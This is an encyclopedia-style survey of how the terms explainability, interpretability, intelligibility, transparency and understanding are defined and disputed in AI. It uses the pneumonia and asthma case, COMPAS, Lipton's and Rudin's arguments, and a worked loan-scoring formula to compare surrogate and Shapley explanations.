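# Explainability, interpretability, intelligibility, transparency and understanding in AI: the dispute over terms

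## The five words and the problem they were meant to name

Researchers, regulators and philosophers use the words explainability, interpretability, intelligibility, transparency and understanding to discuss how people can make sense of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The subject is older than machine learning, but machine learning made it pressing because a computer that fits its own rules to data can end up with rules that nobody wrote and that its builders cannot state. The five words overlap, and some authors use two of them interchangeably where others distinguish them firmly. In the survey chapter *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt warns that the field has no broadly agreed definitions and that his own may contradict other people's.

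### Why people want to follow a model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a large American research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the project rejected them. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a measure of ranking where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted facts about the patient, scored 0.77.

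The reason was a rule found by a third method, which learned explicit rules from the data: pneumonia patients with a history of asthma run a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals had been sending asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A program that followed the rule would have sent them home. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. But they could not find out what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned, perhaps about pregnant women. Higher accuracy would not have ruled out the problem, since new records from the same hospitals would contain the same patterns. With logistic regression, they could find the weight on asthma and change its sign.

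Safety is one of several motives on Mittelstadt's list, which also includes legal compliance, debugging, detecting bias and helping staff work with a system. He adds that nobody may need to know how a prediction came about where errors do little harm. People also mean different things when they complain that they cannot make sense of a decision. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) reports the computer scientist Ed Felten's division of these obstacles into confidentiality, complexity, unreasonableness and injustice. A lender may keep its algorithm secret, or publish one that no layperson can follow. An applicant may also know exactly how the algorithm works and still object that it relies on something no reasonable lender would use, or ask how the result is consistent with the law. Revealing how the algorithm works helps with the first two complaints,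 but only provides a starting point for arguing about the last two.

### The basic vocabulary

A *model* is a trained function that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a score. The items in the input, such as income or age, are called *features*. A model is a *black box* to anyone who cannot follow how it works, either because someone keeps its workings secret or because they are too complex to take in. A court could order a company to disclose a secret model, but disclosure would not make a complex model easier to follow.

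There are two broad ways to produce something people can follow. An *intrinsic* method builds a model that people can follow as it stands, usually by limiting its complexity. A *post-hoc* method analyses or approximates a model that has already been trained. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the inside of a neural network, also usually starts from a trained model. Either kind of method can be *global*, concerning the model's behaviour as a whole, or *local*, concerning a single output.

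Many post-hoc methods build a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the original, either everywhere or only near one input. Its *fidelity* is how closely it matches the original's behavior. Mittelstadt objects to the common practice of calling the surrogate an "explanation" of the original. In philosophy, an explanation is normally a statement of what caused something, and a surrogate is better seen as a tool someone might use to derive such statements.

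A *feature attribution* assigns each feature a number for its part in one output. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) includes two well-known attribution methods, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), in its timeline of the field. LIME fits a linear model, the local surrogate, to the black box's outputs for inputs close to the one in question, and uses the surrogate's weights as the attribution. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players according to what each contributed. The features are the players, and the payout is the difference between this output and a baseline, typically the model's average output.

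### Where the words came from

The name "explainable AI", or XAI, became popular through DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). DARPA announced a programme under that name in 2016 and launched it in May 2017. The same survey credits the abbreviation to van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, who built the "XAI" feature of a training game for US Army officers and described it in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (2004). After a mission, the player could click on a simulated soldier and choose from a menu of questions about what his platoon was doing. The answers came from a task hierarchy that programmers had written by hand, whereas DARPA's programme was about explaining learned models.

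The adjective appeared earlier, in the title of Neches, Swartout and Moore's *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems* (1985). Expert systems were then programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. DARPA was already involved in this work. *Explanations in knowledge systems*, by Swartout, Paris and Moore, describes a framework called Explainable Expert Systems that came out of the agency's earlier Strategic Computing Initiative. The work traces back to Mycin, a medical program of the 1970s that could answer doctors' questions about its advice. According to van Lent and colleagues, developers of such systems had realised early that doctors would not accept a diagnosis without an explanation.

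DARPA chose the word "explainable" deliberately in 2016. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, say that the agency preferred it to "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because it wanted systems that people could understand through effective explanations, and wanted to draw on the psychology of explanation. The programme's intended user asks why the system did something, why it did not do something else, when it fails and when to trust it. Gunning and Aha therefore hold that researchers can judge an explanation only by experiments on the people who receive it. They treat "interpretable models" as one of three technical strategies for reaching explainability.

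Machine learning had an earlier version of the idea of testing on people, under the name *comprehensibility*. In 1988 Donald Michie sorted learning programs into three grades, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets out. A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner states it in a way that helps people perform better than they would after studying only the data. Thirty years later Muggleton and colleagues turned the top grade into a measurement. They defined a program's comprehensibility, in the version that *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) reproduces, as the average accuracy with which people from a given population classify new cases after briefly studying the program and then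 having it taken away. In their experiment, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), participants could not reliably work out a relational concept from the examples alone, but could apply a definition that a learning program had found. On this account comprehensibility depends on both the program and its audience, so the same program could score well with chemists and badly with schoolchildren.

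"Intelligible" arrived in its current technical role by a different road. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, studied models of the form

g(y) = f1(x1) + … + fn(xn)

in which each feature passes through its own curve, however crooked, and the model then adds up the results (g is a fixed transformation of the predicted quantity). A reader can plot each curve and see what that feature contributes. Lou and colleagues rate intelligibility by the form of the equation: three plus signs for a linear model, two for an additive one, one for a model of full complexity. Michie's top grade calls for an experiment on people, whereas anyone can read this rating off the page. They use "intelligible" and "interpretable" for the same property, and "interpretable" appears in the first sentence of their abstract as a word the reader already knows. Of the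 five words it is the hardest to pin to a point of entry.

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a model that also allowed terms for pairs of features, because a heat map can display two features at once. The asthma pattern appeared again, as the graph of one of the model's 56 terms, and an expert could delete or redraw it. The model scored 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of random forests, a standard method whose models are too complex to read. Caruana and colleagues say that intelligible models are usually less accurate, but this one was not less accurate than random forests on this dataset.

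The other two words have long histories outside computing. In law and public administration, transparency requires institutions to disclose how they reach decisions and who answers for them. Mittelstadt uses the word in a similar sense, for how people designed, tested, deployed and governed a system, and treats questions about how a model works as questions of interpretability. Mattioli and colleagues follow a usage common among computer scientists and call an algorithm transparent when a person can comprehend it directly, so a bank could meet either standard without meeting the other.

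Philosophers of science study understanding, which Mittelstadt notes they treat as a good that explanations provide and that is valuable for its own sake. They distinguish the *explanandum*, the thing to be explained, from the *explanans*, what explains it. Mattioli and colleagues trace the interest in such questions back to Aristotle's contrast between knowing that something is so and knowing why. They argue that concern with the relation between explanation and understanding emerged independently in philosophy and AI, and Neches and colleagues were already writing about the "understandability" of expert systems in 1985. Engineers had been using the word in its everyday sense, and philosophy supplied a body of theory about it.

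### A refused loan

Suppose that a bank scores loan applicants by the function

f(x1, x2) = x1 − 2·x2 + x1·x2

where x1 is the applicant's income and x2 is her debt. Both are standardised, which means that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The bank approves the loan when f is above 0. An applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 1.5 scores 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5, and the bank refuses her.

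The short formula stands in for a neural network that nobody can read. Because readers can see the formula, they can check every claim about the "network" against what the model really does, which people can seldom do with a real network.

The letter to the applicant could now contain several quite different explanations. It could tell her that the result would have changed with the same income and a debt below 1, or with the same debt and an income above 1.2. It could give her the weights of a local surrogate, a linear model that the bank fits to the scores of imaginary applicants scattered evenly around her. The weights are +2.5 per unit of income and −1 per unit of debt. Or it could give her Shapley values, which the bank calculates by starting from the average applicant, who scores 0, and switching in her actual figures one at a time. If income goes first, it adds 1 and debt then subtracts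 1.5. If debt goes first, it subtracts 3 and income then adds 2.5. The averages are +1.75 for income and −2.25 for debt, which add up to her score of −0.5.

So the surrogate gives income the larger number, while the Shapley values give debt the larger one. Neither is wrong. The surrogate's weights measure how fast the score changes near this applicant, and the Shapley values divide the difference between her score and the average applicant's among the features.

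The surrogate is also accurate only locally. For someone with an average income and a debt of −1, it predicts a score of −0.5, a refusal, while the model gives 2 and approves. None of these letters would reveal the model's oddest feature, its own version of the asthma rule. Once income goes above 2, additional debt raises the score. Someone who could see the formula would spot this quickly, because the score changes by x1 − 2 for each unit of debt. The formula itself counts as intelligible under the pairwise form of the 2015 paper, but not under the additive form of the 2012 paper, which excludes the product x1·x2.

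Suppose two employees of the bank both call the system explainable, one because software can attach a pair of attributions to every refusal, and the other because she can tell any refused applicant what would have got them the loan. Have they said the same thing?

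## How the definitions conflict

Whether the bank's two employees said the same thing depends on which definition they had in mind. *Clarifying Model Transparency* (Raj, 2025) calls a model explainable when someone can give understandable reasons for its individual outputs, usually with a post-hoc method. Both employees can do that. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) defines explainability as the user's ability to understand the system's logic, so the employees would have to find out what applicants understood from their letters before calling the model explainable. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) says an explanation should be accurate as well as understandable, and calls it more complete the more situations it lets people anticipate. A pair of attributions for one applicant would not be very complete in this sense, because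 it doesn't show how the model treats anyone else.

### Lipton's analysis of "interpretability"

Lipton observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that machine learning papers often called a model interpretable without saying what that meant. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the word was ill-defined and the claims only looked scientific. After reading the literature, he concluded that the word was ill-defined and covered several distinct ideas. Later authors keep returning to this argument.

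He began by asking why people want interpretability. A model's test score requires only its predictions and the right answers, so people who also ask for interpretability must want something the score doesn't measure. The papers he read mentioned quite different goals: trust, causal knowledge, transferability to new conditions, useful information and fair treatment. If trust means confidence that a model is accurate, a good enough test score provides it and interpretability adds nothing. If trust means being comfortable handing over control, it also matters which cases the model gets wrong, since relying on a model that errs only where people err is no worse than relying on people.

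Transferability concerns whether a model will still work when conditions change, including changes the model itself causes. Lipton's examples include the pneumonia model and credit scoring. Borrowers can raise their credit scores by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before, which improves their debt ratio but not their ability to repay. A researcher seeking causal knowledge wants hypotheses to test by experiment. A doctor seeking useful information may be satisfied with a program that shows her similar past cases, even if she learns nothing about how it works. Someone challenging an unfair decision needs claims specific enough to be proved false, and some way to change the decision if they are.

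Lipton then turned to the properties and methods that people call interpretable. Some concern *transparency*, or how the model works, and he found three versions of it.

A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. The loan formula easily meets this definition. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton thinks that human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. Decision trees are harder to classify, because a tree can be enormous even when the path that any one case takes through it is short.

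A model has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense by itself. Lipton equates this with what Lou and colleagues call intelligibility. In the loan formula, for example, the −2 is the effect of each unit of debt on the result for an applicant with an average income. A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs does not qualify. Lipton also warns that such readings are fragile, because the weight that links vaccination to the risk of flu can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

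*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, even on new data, but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. A bank could have this proof and still be unable to tell a refused applicant anything useful.

*Post-hoc interpretability* is a rival meaning of the word. It refers to extracting useful information from a trained model, through text, pictures, local surrogates or similar examples, without necessarily learning how the model works. Lipton's best argument that this is a different idea is that people explain their decisions even though nobody can simulate a brain or break it into parts that each make sense. Those explanations may come from a process quite separate from the one that produced the decision. So anyone who calls human decisions interpretable must mean something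 other than transparency. Lipton also warns that such explanations can mislead. Admissions officers have cited "leadership" or "originality" to cover for discrimination, and developers who tune explanations to please their audience could end up doing the same thing on a larger scale.

These distinctions undermine the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A linear model loses simulatability if it has too many features, and decomposability if its features are heavily engineered. Neural networks usually take raw or lightly processed inputs, which are meaningful, while a linear model often needs engineered ones to match their accuracy. Lipton concludes that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a very large linear model, a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) nevertheless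 counts deep trees and high-dimensional linear models as interpretable, provided that their inputs are. Both positions could be right, because the survey's condition is close to decomposability, while Lipton's objection to large models is about simulatability.

Lipton wanted to prevent this sort of confusion by asking authors to specify a definition whenever they claim interpretability. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), he said more bluntly that researchers must move past the word and decide which definitions to focus on.

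### The definitions side by side

Some definitions of interpretability and explanation are circular when taken together, because each relies on the other term. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability in terms of explaining, and admit that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. The *XAI Handbook* (2021), which collects definitions, quotes Lundberg and Lee, the inventors of SHAP, who define an explanation as an "interpretable approximation" of the original model.

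Tim Miller treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as equivalent. Rogha's *Explain to Decide* (2023) gives Miller's definition as how well a person can understand a model's decisions in a given context. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) attributes a comparative version to him, in which one model is more interpretable than another if its decisions are easier to understand. The *XAI Handbook* quotes nearly the same idea from Dam and colleagues, but lists it as a definition of explanation.

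Other authors distinguish interpretation from explanation. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Montavon and colleagues interpret a concept such as "dog", which nobody can look at directly in the top layer of a network, by constructing an input, such as an image, that strongly activates the corresponding neuron and so serves as a prototype. They define an explanation as the features that contributed to the decision in a single case. An interpretation can therefore exist before anyone gives the network a particular photograph to classify.

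Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, responded to Lipton by counting strings such as "explain" and "interpret" in conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016. Explanation terms were much more frequent in cognitive science than in machine learning, computer vision or language processing. They appeared near "participant" and "task" in cognitive science, and near "model" and words for data in the other fields. This is weak evidence about AI, since the count could not distinguish a paper about explaining a program from one that explains a memory experiment.

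Doran and colleagues' classification is more useful. Users of an *interpretable* system can study how its mathematics turns inputs into outputs. A *comprehensible* system may be opaque inside, but it produces words or pictures that users can use to build their own explanation. Doran and colleagues liken a doctor to a comprehensible system for her patients and an interpretable one for her colleagues. They don't call either kind "truly explainable", because the user still does the reasoning.

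Later definitions come from several disciplines. Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues complained in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) that researchers wrongly use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek wrote *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) for medicine, and Zerilli wrote *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022) for philosophers of science. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler wrote *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) for physicists. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical theory from which engineers could derive interpretable models, and *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) offers a framework for recording how a method arrives at an explanation.

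| Author | Year | Term | Definition | What has the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | 2012 | Intelligibility | An equation that adds up separate, plottable curves | Model |
| Lipton | 2016 | Transparency | Some grasp of how a model works as a whole, part by part, or in training | Model or training algorithm |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | 2017 | Interpretability | "ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human" | System in relation to a person |
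| Miller, as Rogha reports him | 2017 | Interpretability, explainability | How well a person can understand the model's decisions in a given context | Decision in relation to a person |
| Montavon and colleagues | 2017 | Interpretation | Mapping of an abstract concept into a domain that people can make sense of | The mapping |
| Montavon and colleagues | 2017 | Explanation | The features in that domain that contributed to one decision | The set of features |
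| Doran and colleagues | 2017 | Interpretability | The user can see, study and understand how the mathematics takes inputs to outputs | System in relation to a user |
| Gilpin and colleagues | 2018 | Explainability | Interpretability plus completeness: people can understand the account, and it is accurate | Explanation, and by extension model |
| Rosenfeld and Richardson | 2019 | Explainability | The user's ability to understand the system's logic | Relation between user and system |
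| Arrieta and colleagues | 2019 | Explainability | An interface that is both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to people | Interface between system and person |
| Markus and colleagues | 2020 | Explainability | Either the model is interpretable by itself, or an interpretable and faithful explanation accompanies it | System, including any explanation |
| *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* | 2021 | Transparency | A human can understand the model's algorithmic behaviour mechanistically | Model in relation to a person |
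| Zerilli | 2022 | Interpretability | The person whom a decision affects can understand the explanation | Explanation |
| Raj | 2025 | Interpretability | How far a person can grasp the general principles by which the model decides | Model |
| Raj | 2025 | Explainability | Capacity to supply an interface or extra information that clarifies the model's behaviour, especially single predictions | Model plus an added method |
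| Gambhir and colleagues | 2026 | Interpretability | Ability to understand or approximate the model's inner workings | Model |
| Gambhir and colleagues | 2026 | Explainability | Ability to map that interpretation onto existing knowledge of the domain | Model in relation to a science |
| Barbiero and colleagues | 2026 | Interpretability | The model shares the user's concepts, depends only on them, and combines them in ways the user can work through | Model in relation to a person or an AI |
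| Zhong | 2026 | Interpretability | Degree to which an observer can derive meaningful understanding from something | Model, data or explanation, in relation to an observer |
| Zhong | 2026 | Explainability | Capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make an outcome understandable | Outcome, for a given audience |

### What the definitions disagree about

The last column shows disagreement about the *bearer*, the thing that has the property. Zerilli, the most explicit, notes that other authors sometimes call systems interpretable, but says that in his usage only explanations are. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the letter is interpretable, but not whether the loan model is. The letter could be perfectly interpretable even if nobody can read the network behind it. Zhong defines interpretability separately for data, models and explanations.

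Authors also have different *audiences* in mind. Zerilli is thinking of the person refused a loan, while Gambhir and colleagues are thinking of working scientists. Some do not require the audience to be human. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, want explanations for users "be they humans or machines", and Barbiero and colleagues let the designer choose the target, which may be another AI. The *XAI Handbook* rejects this, arguing that once a machine consumes the output with no human in the loop, the output is part of a verification system and no longer serves to explain.

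Some definitions describe a passive property and others an act. For Arrieta and colleagues, interpretability is a passive characteristic, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, while explainability involves actions that clarify how the model works. Zhong treats both as things people do. Interpreting is reading sense out of the evidence, and explaining is giving sense to somebody else. Erasmus and colleagues also treat interpretation as an activity, but one that people perform on an explanation. The difference could matter to a regulator. If explainability is a capacity, the bank's model can have it before anyone writes a letter, but a rule requiring the act of explaining would oblige the bank to write the letters.

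Authors disagree about which term includes which. Raj says that every interpretable model is explainable, but that some explainable models are not interpretable. Gilpin and colleagues reverse this, saying that explainable models are interpretable by default but interpretable models are not always explainable. Zhong found authors on both sides and others who use the words interchangeably, but the selection of papers cannot show which usage is most common. Čyras and colleagues add that some modern logic-based systems are effectively interpretable, yet people find it hard to explain how they work.

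Raj and Rogha assign the questions "how" and "why" to opposite terms. Raj associates interpretability with how a model works in general and explainability with why it made a particular prediction. Rogha associates interpretability with why a model produced its output and explainability with how its internal procedure works.

### A reversal worked through

The clash over inclusion is clearest in the physics paper by Gambhir and colleagues, who say that interpretability concerns a model's structure, while explainability concerns its scientific content. On their account, Newton's law of gravitation would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant were 1, because the equation would have the same form. To explain a model, a scientist must also connect what she has learned from it to existing knowledge in her field.

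That gives four possible combinations. Newtonian gravity is both interpretable and explainable. A layer of an image network can be interpretable but not explainable, because a researcher can inspect the patterns it responds to and still be unable to relate them to anything physical. Commercial language models whose workings users cannot access are neither. There are "in general" no models that are explainable but not interpretable, because nobody can relate a model's workings to domain knowledge before identifying some of them. The hardest example they consider is a prediction in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, at an order of approximation so high that the integrals are almost impossible. Physicists can still recognise how the result depends on the strength of the force, and this partial interpretation makes the prediction explainable.

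In the usage Raj describes, some systems are explainable but not interpretable, so the supposedly empty category has members. One of Raj's examples is a network that classifies handwritten digits. A SHAP heat map can show which pixels led it to classify an image as a 7, but nobody can state the general procedure it has learned. Cynthia Rudin draws a similar line between interpretable models and explained black boxes. Gambhir and colleagues say their definitions match common usage in the AI community, and Raj also claims to follow prevalent usage.

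On the loan model, the two sets of definitions give these verdicts:

| What the bank has | Raj | Gambhir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An unreadable network and a local surrogate with weights of +2.5 and −1 | Explainable, not interpretable | Partly interpretable; explainable if someone can connect the weights to what lenders know about income and debt |
| The formula itself, including the rule that debt raises the score once income exceeds 2 | Interpretable and therefore explainable | Interpretable; the odd rule is not explainable until someone finds a reason for it in lending |

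Much of this conflict comes from how much each definition requires. Gambhir and colleagues count even an approximate account of how outputs relate to inputs as some interpretability, so the surrogate already provides a little. Raj reserves the word for a grasp of how the whole model works. Under Gambhir and colleagues' looser definition, a black box with a decent post-hoc explanation cannot be wholly uninterpretable. Their claim that this category is empty therefore follows almost directly from the definitions, and no experiment on a neural network could refute it.

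Some of the remaining conflict comes from what the terms are applied to. Markus and colleagues adopt the definition of explainability from Gilpin and colleagues, in which interpretability is one component, but they also agree with Raj that an opaque model can be part of an explainable system. These positions are compatible because Markus and colleagues apply "interpretable" to explanations as well as to models. Every explainable system then contains something interpretable, but it may be the explanation rather than the model.

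A real difference remains over whether an explanation must connect to domain knowledge. The heat map satisfies Raj without any theory of handwriting, whereas Gambhir and colleagues would ask how it relates to existing knowledge of the subject. Authors also disagree about which term should include that requirement. The *Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* makes it part of interpretability, requiring that the "understandable terms" of an explanation come from domain knowledge related to the task, while the physicists say that interpretability has nothing to do with domain knowledge.

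### Intelligibility, transparency and understanding

Caruana and colleagues treated random forests as too complex to read, but Zerilli classes them as *intelligible*. He distinguishes three kinds of access to a system. Every technical system is *tractable*, because it consists of computable operations that someone could write out. A system is *intelligible* if an expert can inspect it, and *fathomable* if she can take it in all at once, which Lipton calls *simulatability*. Simple linear regression has all three properties. Long lists of rules and random forests are tractable and intelligible but not fathomable, and convolutional networks, support vector machines and human beings are only tractable.

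Doran and colleagues, however, list support vector machines among their standard examples of interpretable models. Zerilli explains intelligibility mainly by linearity, which leaves unclear whether the loan formula is intelligible. The formula's product term makes it non-linear, but anyone can work through it in one line.

"Intelligibility" has at least two further senses. Markus and colleagues report a usage in which it means how well a person can predict the effect of a change in the system on its output. Measuring that would require testing people, whereas Lou and colleagues count plus signs. Čyras and colleagues use the word for the aim of the whole field, which they describe as making AI systems intelligible to their users.

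Definitions of *transparency* vary even more. At one extreme, Zerilli quotes David Leslie's remark that in a restricted sense all machine learning models are transparent, because each is a closed system of computable operations. At the other, Rosenfeld and Richardson require that the user readily understand the account of the system and that the account's logic be identical to the system's. A small decision tree can meet both requirements, but a local surrogate cannot, however clear it is, because it is a separate model. Since the first requirement depends on the user, the same tree could be transparent to a statistician but not to her client.

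Doran and colleagues use "opaque", the opposite of "transparent", both for black boxes that are secret and for those that are complex. Mittelstadt uses "transparency" in a different, institutional sense. If a bank published every weight of its network, he would still want to know who chose the training data and who is responsible for mistakes.

Other authors treat transparency as part of interpretability. Markus and colleagues call a model transparent if it is interpretable by itself. According to *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), Arrieta and colleagues pair transparency with interpretability, and understandability with intelligibility.

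Most of these definitions rely on *understanding*, but few define it. Markus and colleagues object that definitions like Doshi-Velez and Kim's give the user a central role but don't say what it means for something to be understandable. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* treats the other terms as properties of systems, and understanding as dependent on the recipient's abilities and expertise. Rosenfeld and Richardson drop this distinction when they identify explainability with the understanding the user has achieved. Zhong keeps the distinction and insists that only observation can show whether a recipient has understood.

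Authors also disagree about what needs to be understood. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* requires mechanistic understanding. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* describes the definitions of Montavon and colleagues as concerning functional understanding, an understanding of how inputs map to outputs. The refused applicant who learns that a debt below 1 would have got her the loan has a little functional understanding but knows nothing about the mechanism.

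Researchers also disagree about how much accuracy an explanation should give up so that people can follow it. Gilpin and colleagues call it "fundamentally unethical" to win trust with a simplified description whose limitations users cannot understand. They also cite a warning that people tend to prefer simple explanations, so researchers who rely on human judgements of explanations may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. Doran and colleagues doubt that completeness is always desirable. They point out that a doctor may explain a complex diagnosis using the patient's own incomplete and partly inaccurate ideas, or leave out worrying details that are irrelevant to the treatment.

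## The view that interpretable and explainable models are different things

The accuracy of an explanation matters most when a model helps decide who goes to prison or who gets treatment. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models that need no separate explanation in such cases, so that nobody has to give up accuracy in an explanation. She calls a model "interpretable" only if a person can follow it as it stands. She uses "explainable" for a black box with a second model attached that imitates it. Using one word for both kinds of system hides a difference in safety. Rudin also notes that European rules on a "right to an explanation" leave unclear whether the explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful to the model, so a bank might satisfy them with a letter that describes only the imitation.

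### Rudin's case

Rudin gives no general definition of interpretability because she thinks it differs between domains. Usually it means that designers have constrained the model's form, either to make it useful to someone or to fit what people know about the subject. They might limit the number of terms, or require the output to rise whenever a certain input rises. If the lender had required that more debt never raise a score, the loan formula could not have contained its odd rule, and no one would have had to find it. Rudin also describes a spectrum from models whose variables people can understand all together to models with only light constraints.

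Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its maker keeps the calculation secret. Rudin compares it with three rules that the CORELS algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict that no one else will be arrested. On the Florida data, COMPAS and the three rules had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions.

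A judge who reads the three rules can see that they leave out the seriousness of the current charge, and can take it into account. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves it out too, but many judges may not know that. Someone also has to type in COMPAS's 130 inputs. If typists get 1% of them wrong, independently of each other, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file. When a black box is paired with a second model that explains it, engineers have to troubleshoot both if something goes wrong.

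Rudin says the documentation for COMPAS indicates that the model would be interpretable if its maker published it. That makes COMPAS an awkward example, since it would then be a black box only because it is secret.

People who defend black boxes usually say that these models predict better. Rudin replies that there is often no significant difference when the data are structured and the features meaningful, as in a table of incomes and debts. She worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped more, because the team could then correct the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest and told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Rudin and her colleagues entered an additive model instead, which won a prize. She reports no difference in performance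 between interpretable models and explained black boxes on the FICO data.

Rudin also has a reason to expect interpretable models to match black boxes in other domains. Finite data often leave many different models about equally accurate, and she calls this collection the *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read, though finding it may be computationally very hard. This is a conjecture, and her best evidence comes from tabular data. Accordingly, she proposes only that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.

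### Must a post-hoc explanation be wrong?

Rudin's best-known claim is that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". She reasons that an explanation completely faithful to what the original model computes would equal the original, and nobody would then need the original. So an explanation used alongside a black box must differ from it somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and people who can't tell which 10% can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

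This argument works if an explanation is a second model meant to replicate the first, as Rudin has in mind. But "equal" can mean having the same outputs or having the same internal parts. Suppose the bank's network has a million weights and computes exactly the loan formula. The formula then gives the same output as the network for every applicant, though it is not a copy of the weights. Full fidelity requires only the same outputs, which a much shorter description can sometimes provide. Rudin allows for this in a parenthesis, where she says that the original model would then be interpretable. The bank could replace the network with the formula. Her practical advice therefore still holds, but it rests on a choice between using an exact description and accepting an inexact one, not on exact explanations being impossible.

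An explanation can also be exactly true but incomplete. "Each unit of debt changes the score by x1 − 2" holds for every applicant, but it doesn't determine anyone's score, because it would still hold if the bank added a bonus that depended on income alone. The refused applicant's letter about needing a debt below 1 is just as true but gives her even less information about the model.

The local surrogate can be wrong, and the loan model shows exactly where. For the applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 1.5, the surrogate is

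g(x1, x2) = −0.5 + 2.5·(x1 − 1) − (x2 − 1.5)

and subtracting it from the model leaves

f(x1, x2) − g(x1, x2) = (x1 − 1)·(x2 − 1.5)

The error is the change in income multiplied by the change in debt. If only one of them changes, the error is zero, however large the change. For example, if her debt doubles to 3 and her income stays the same, both the model and the surrogate give −2.

When income and debt both change, the surrogate can mislead her even when the changes are small. With an income of 1.1 and a debt of 1.23, the surrogate gives +0.02, an approval, but the model gives −0.007, a refusal. The error grows further from her own figures. For someone whose income and debt are both −1, the surrogate gives −3, a refusal, but the model gives 2, an approval.

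The bank could catch that mistake by running both models on the same person. Rudin is therefore too pessimistic about whether anyone can know which tenth of the explanations fail, at least where failure means a different output. The applicant can't run this check because she has only the letter. Comparing outputs also wouldn't show whether the two models reach the same answer for the same reasons.

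Rudin considers that last problem the more important one. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it even after allowing for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. A model that does use race could still approximate COMPAS quite well. Telling a defendant "the model predicts you will be arrested because you are black" would then be wrong about COMPAS, even if it correctly described the approximation. Like Mittelstadt, she objects to calling such approximations explanations, and she proposes "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead. Those terms would also suit heat maps of images. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially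 the same on a picture of a dog.

Defenders of post-hoc methods mostly accept that the explanations are inaccurate but deny that this is reason enough to reject them. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that an interpretable model simplifies the world much as a post-hoc explanation simplifies a model, and that both are useful if people know where they diverge from what they represent. This comparison leaves out that the interpretable model makes the decision, while the post-hoc explanation only describes the model that does. If a bank scores applicants with a readable formula, the formula may predict repayment poorly, but it is still the actual basis for a refusal. If the bank instead uses a network and explains it with a surrogate, the network diverges from the world and the surrogate also diverges from the network.

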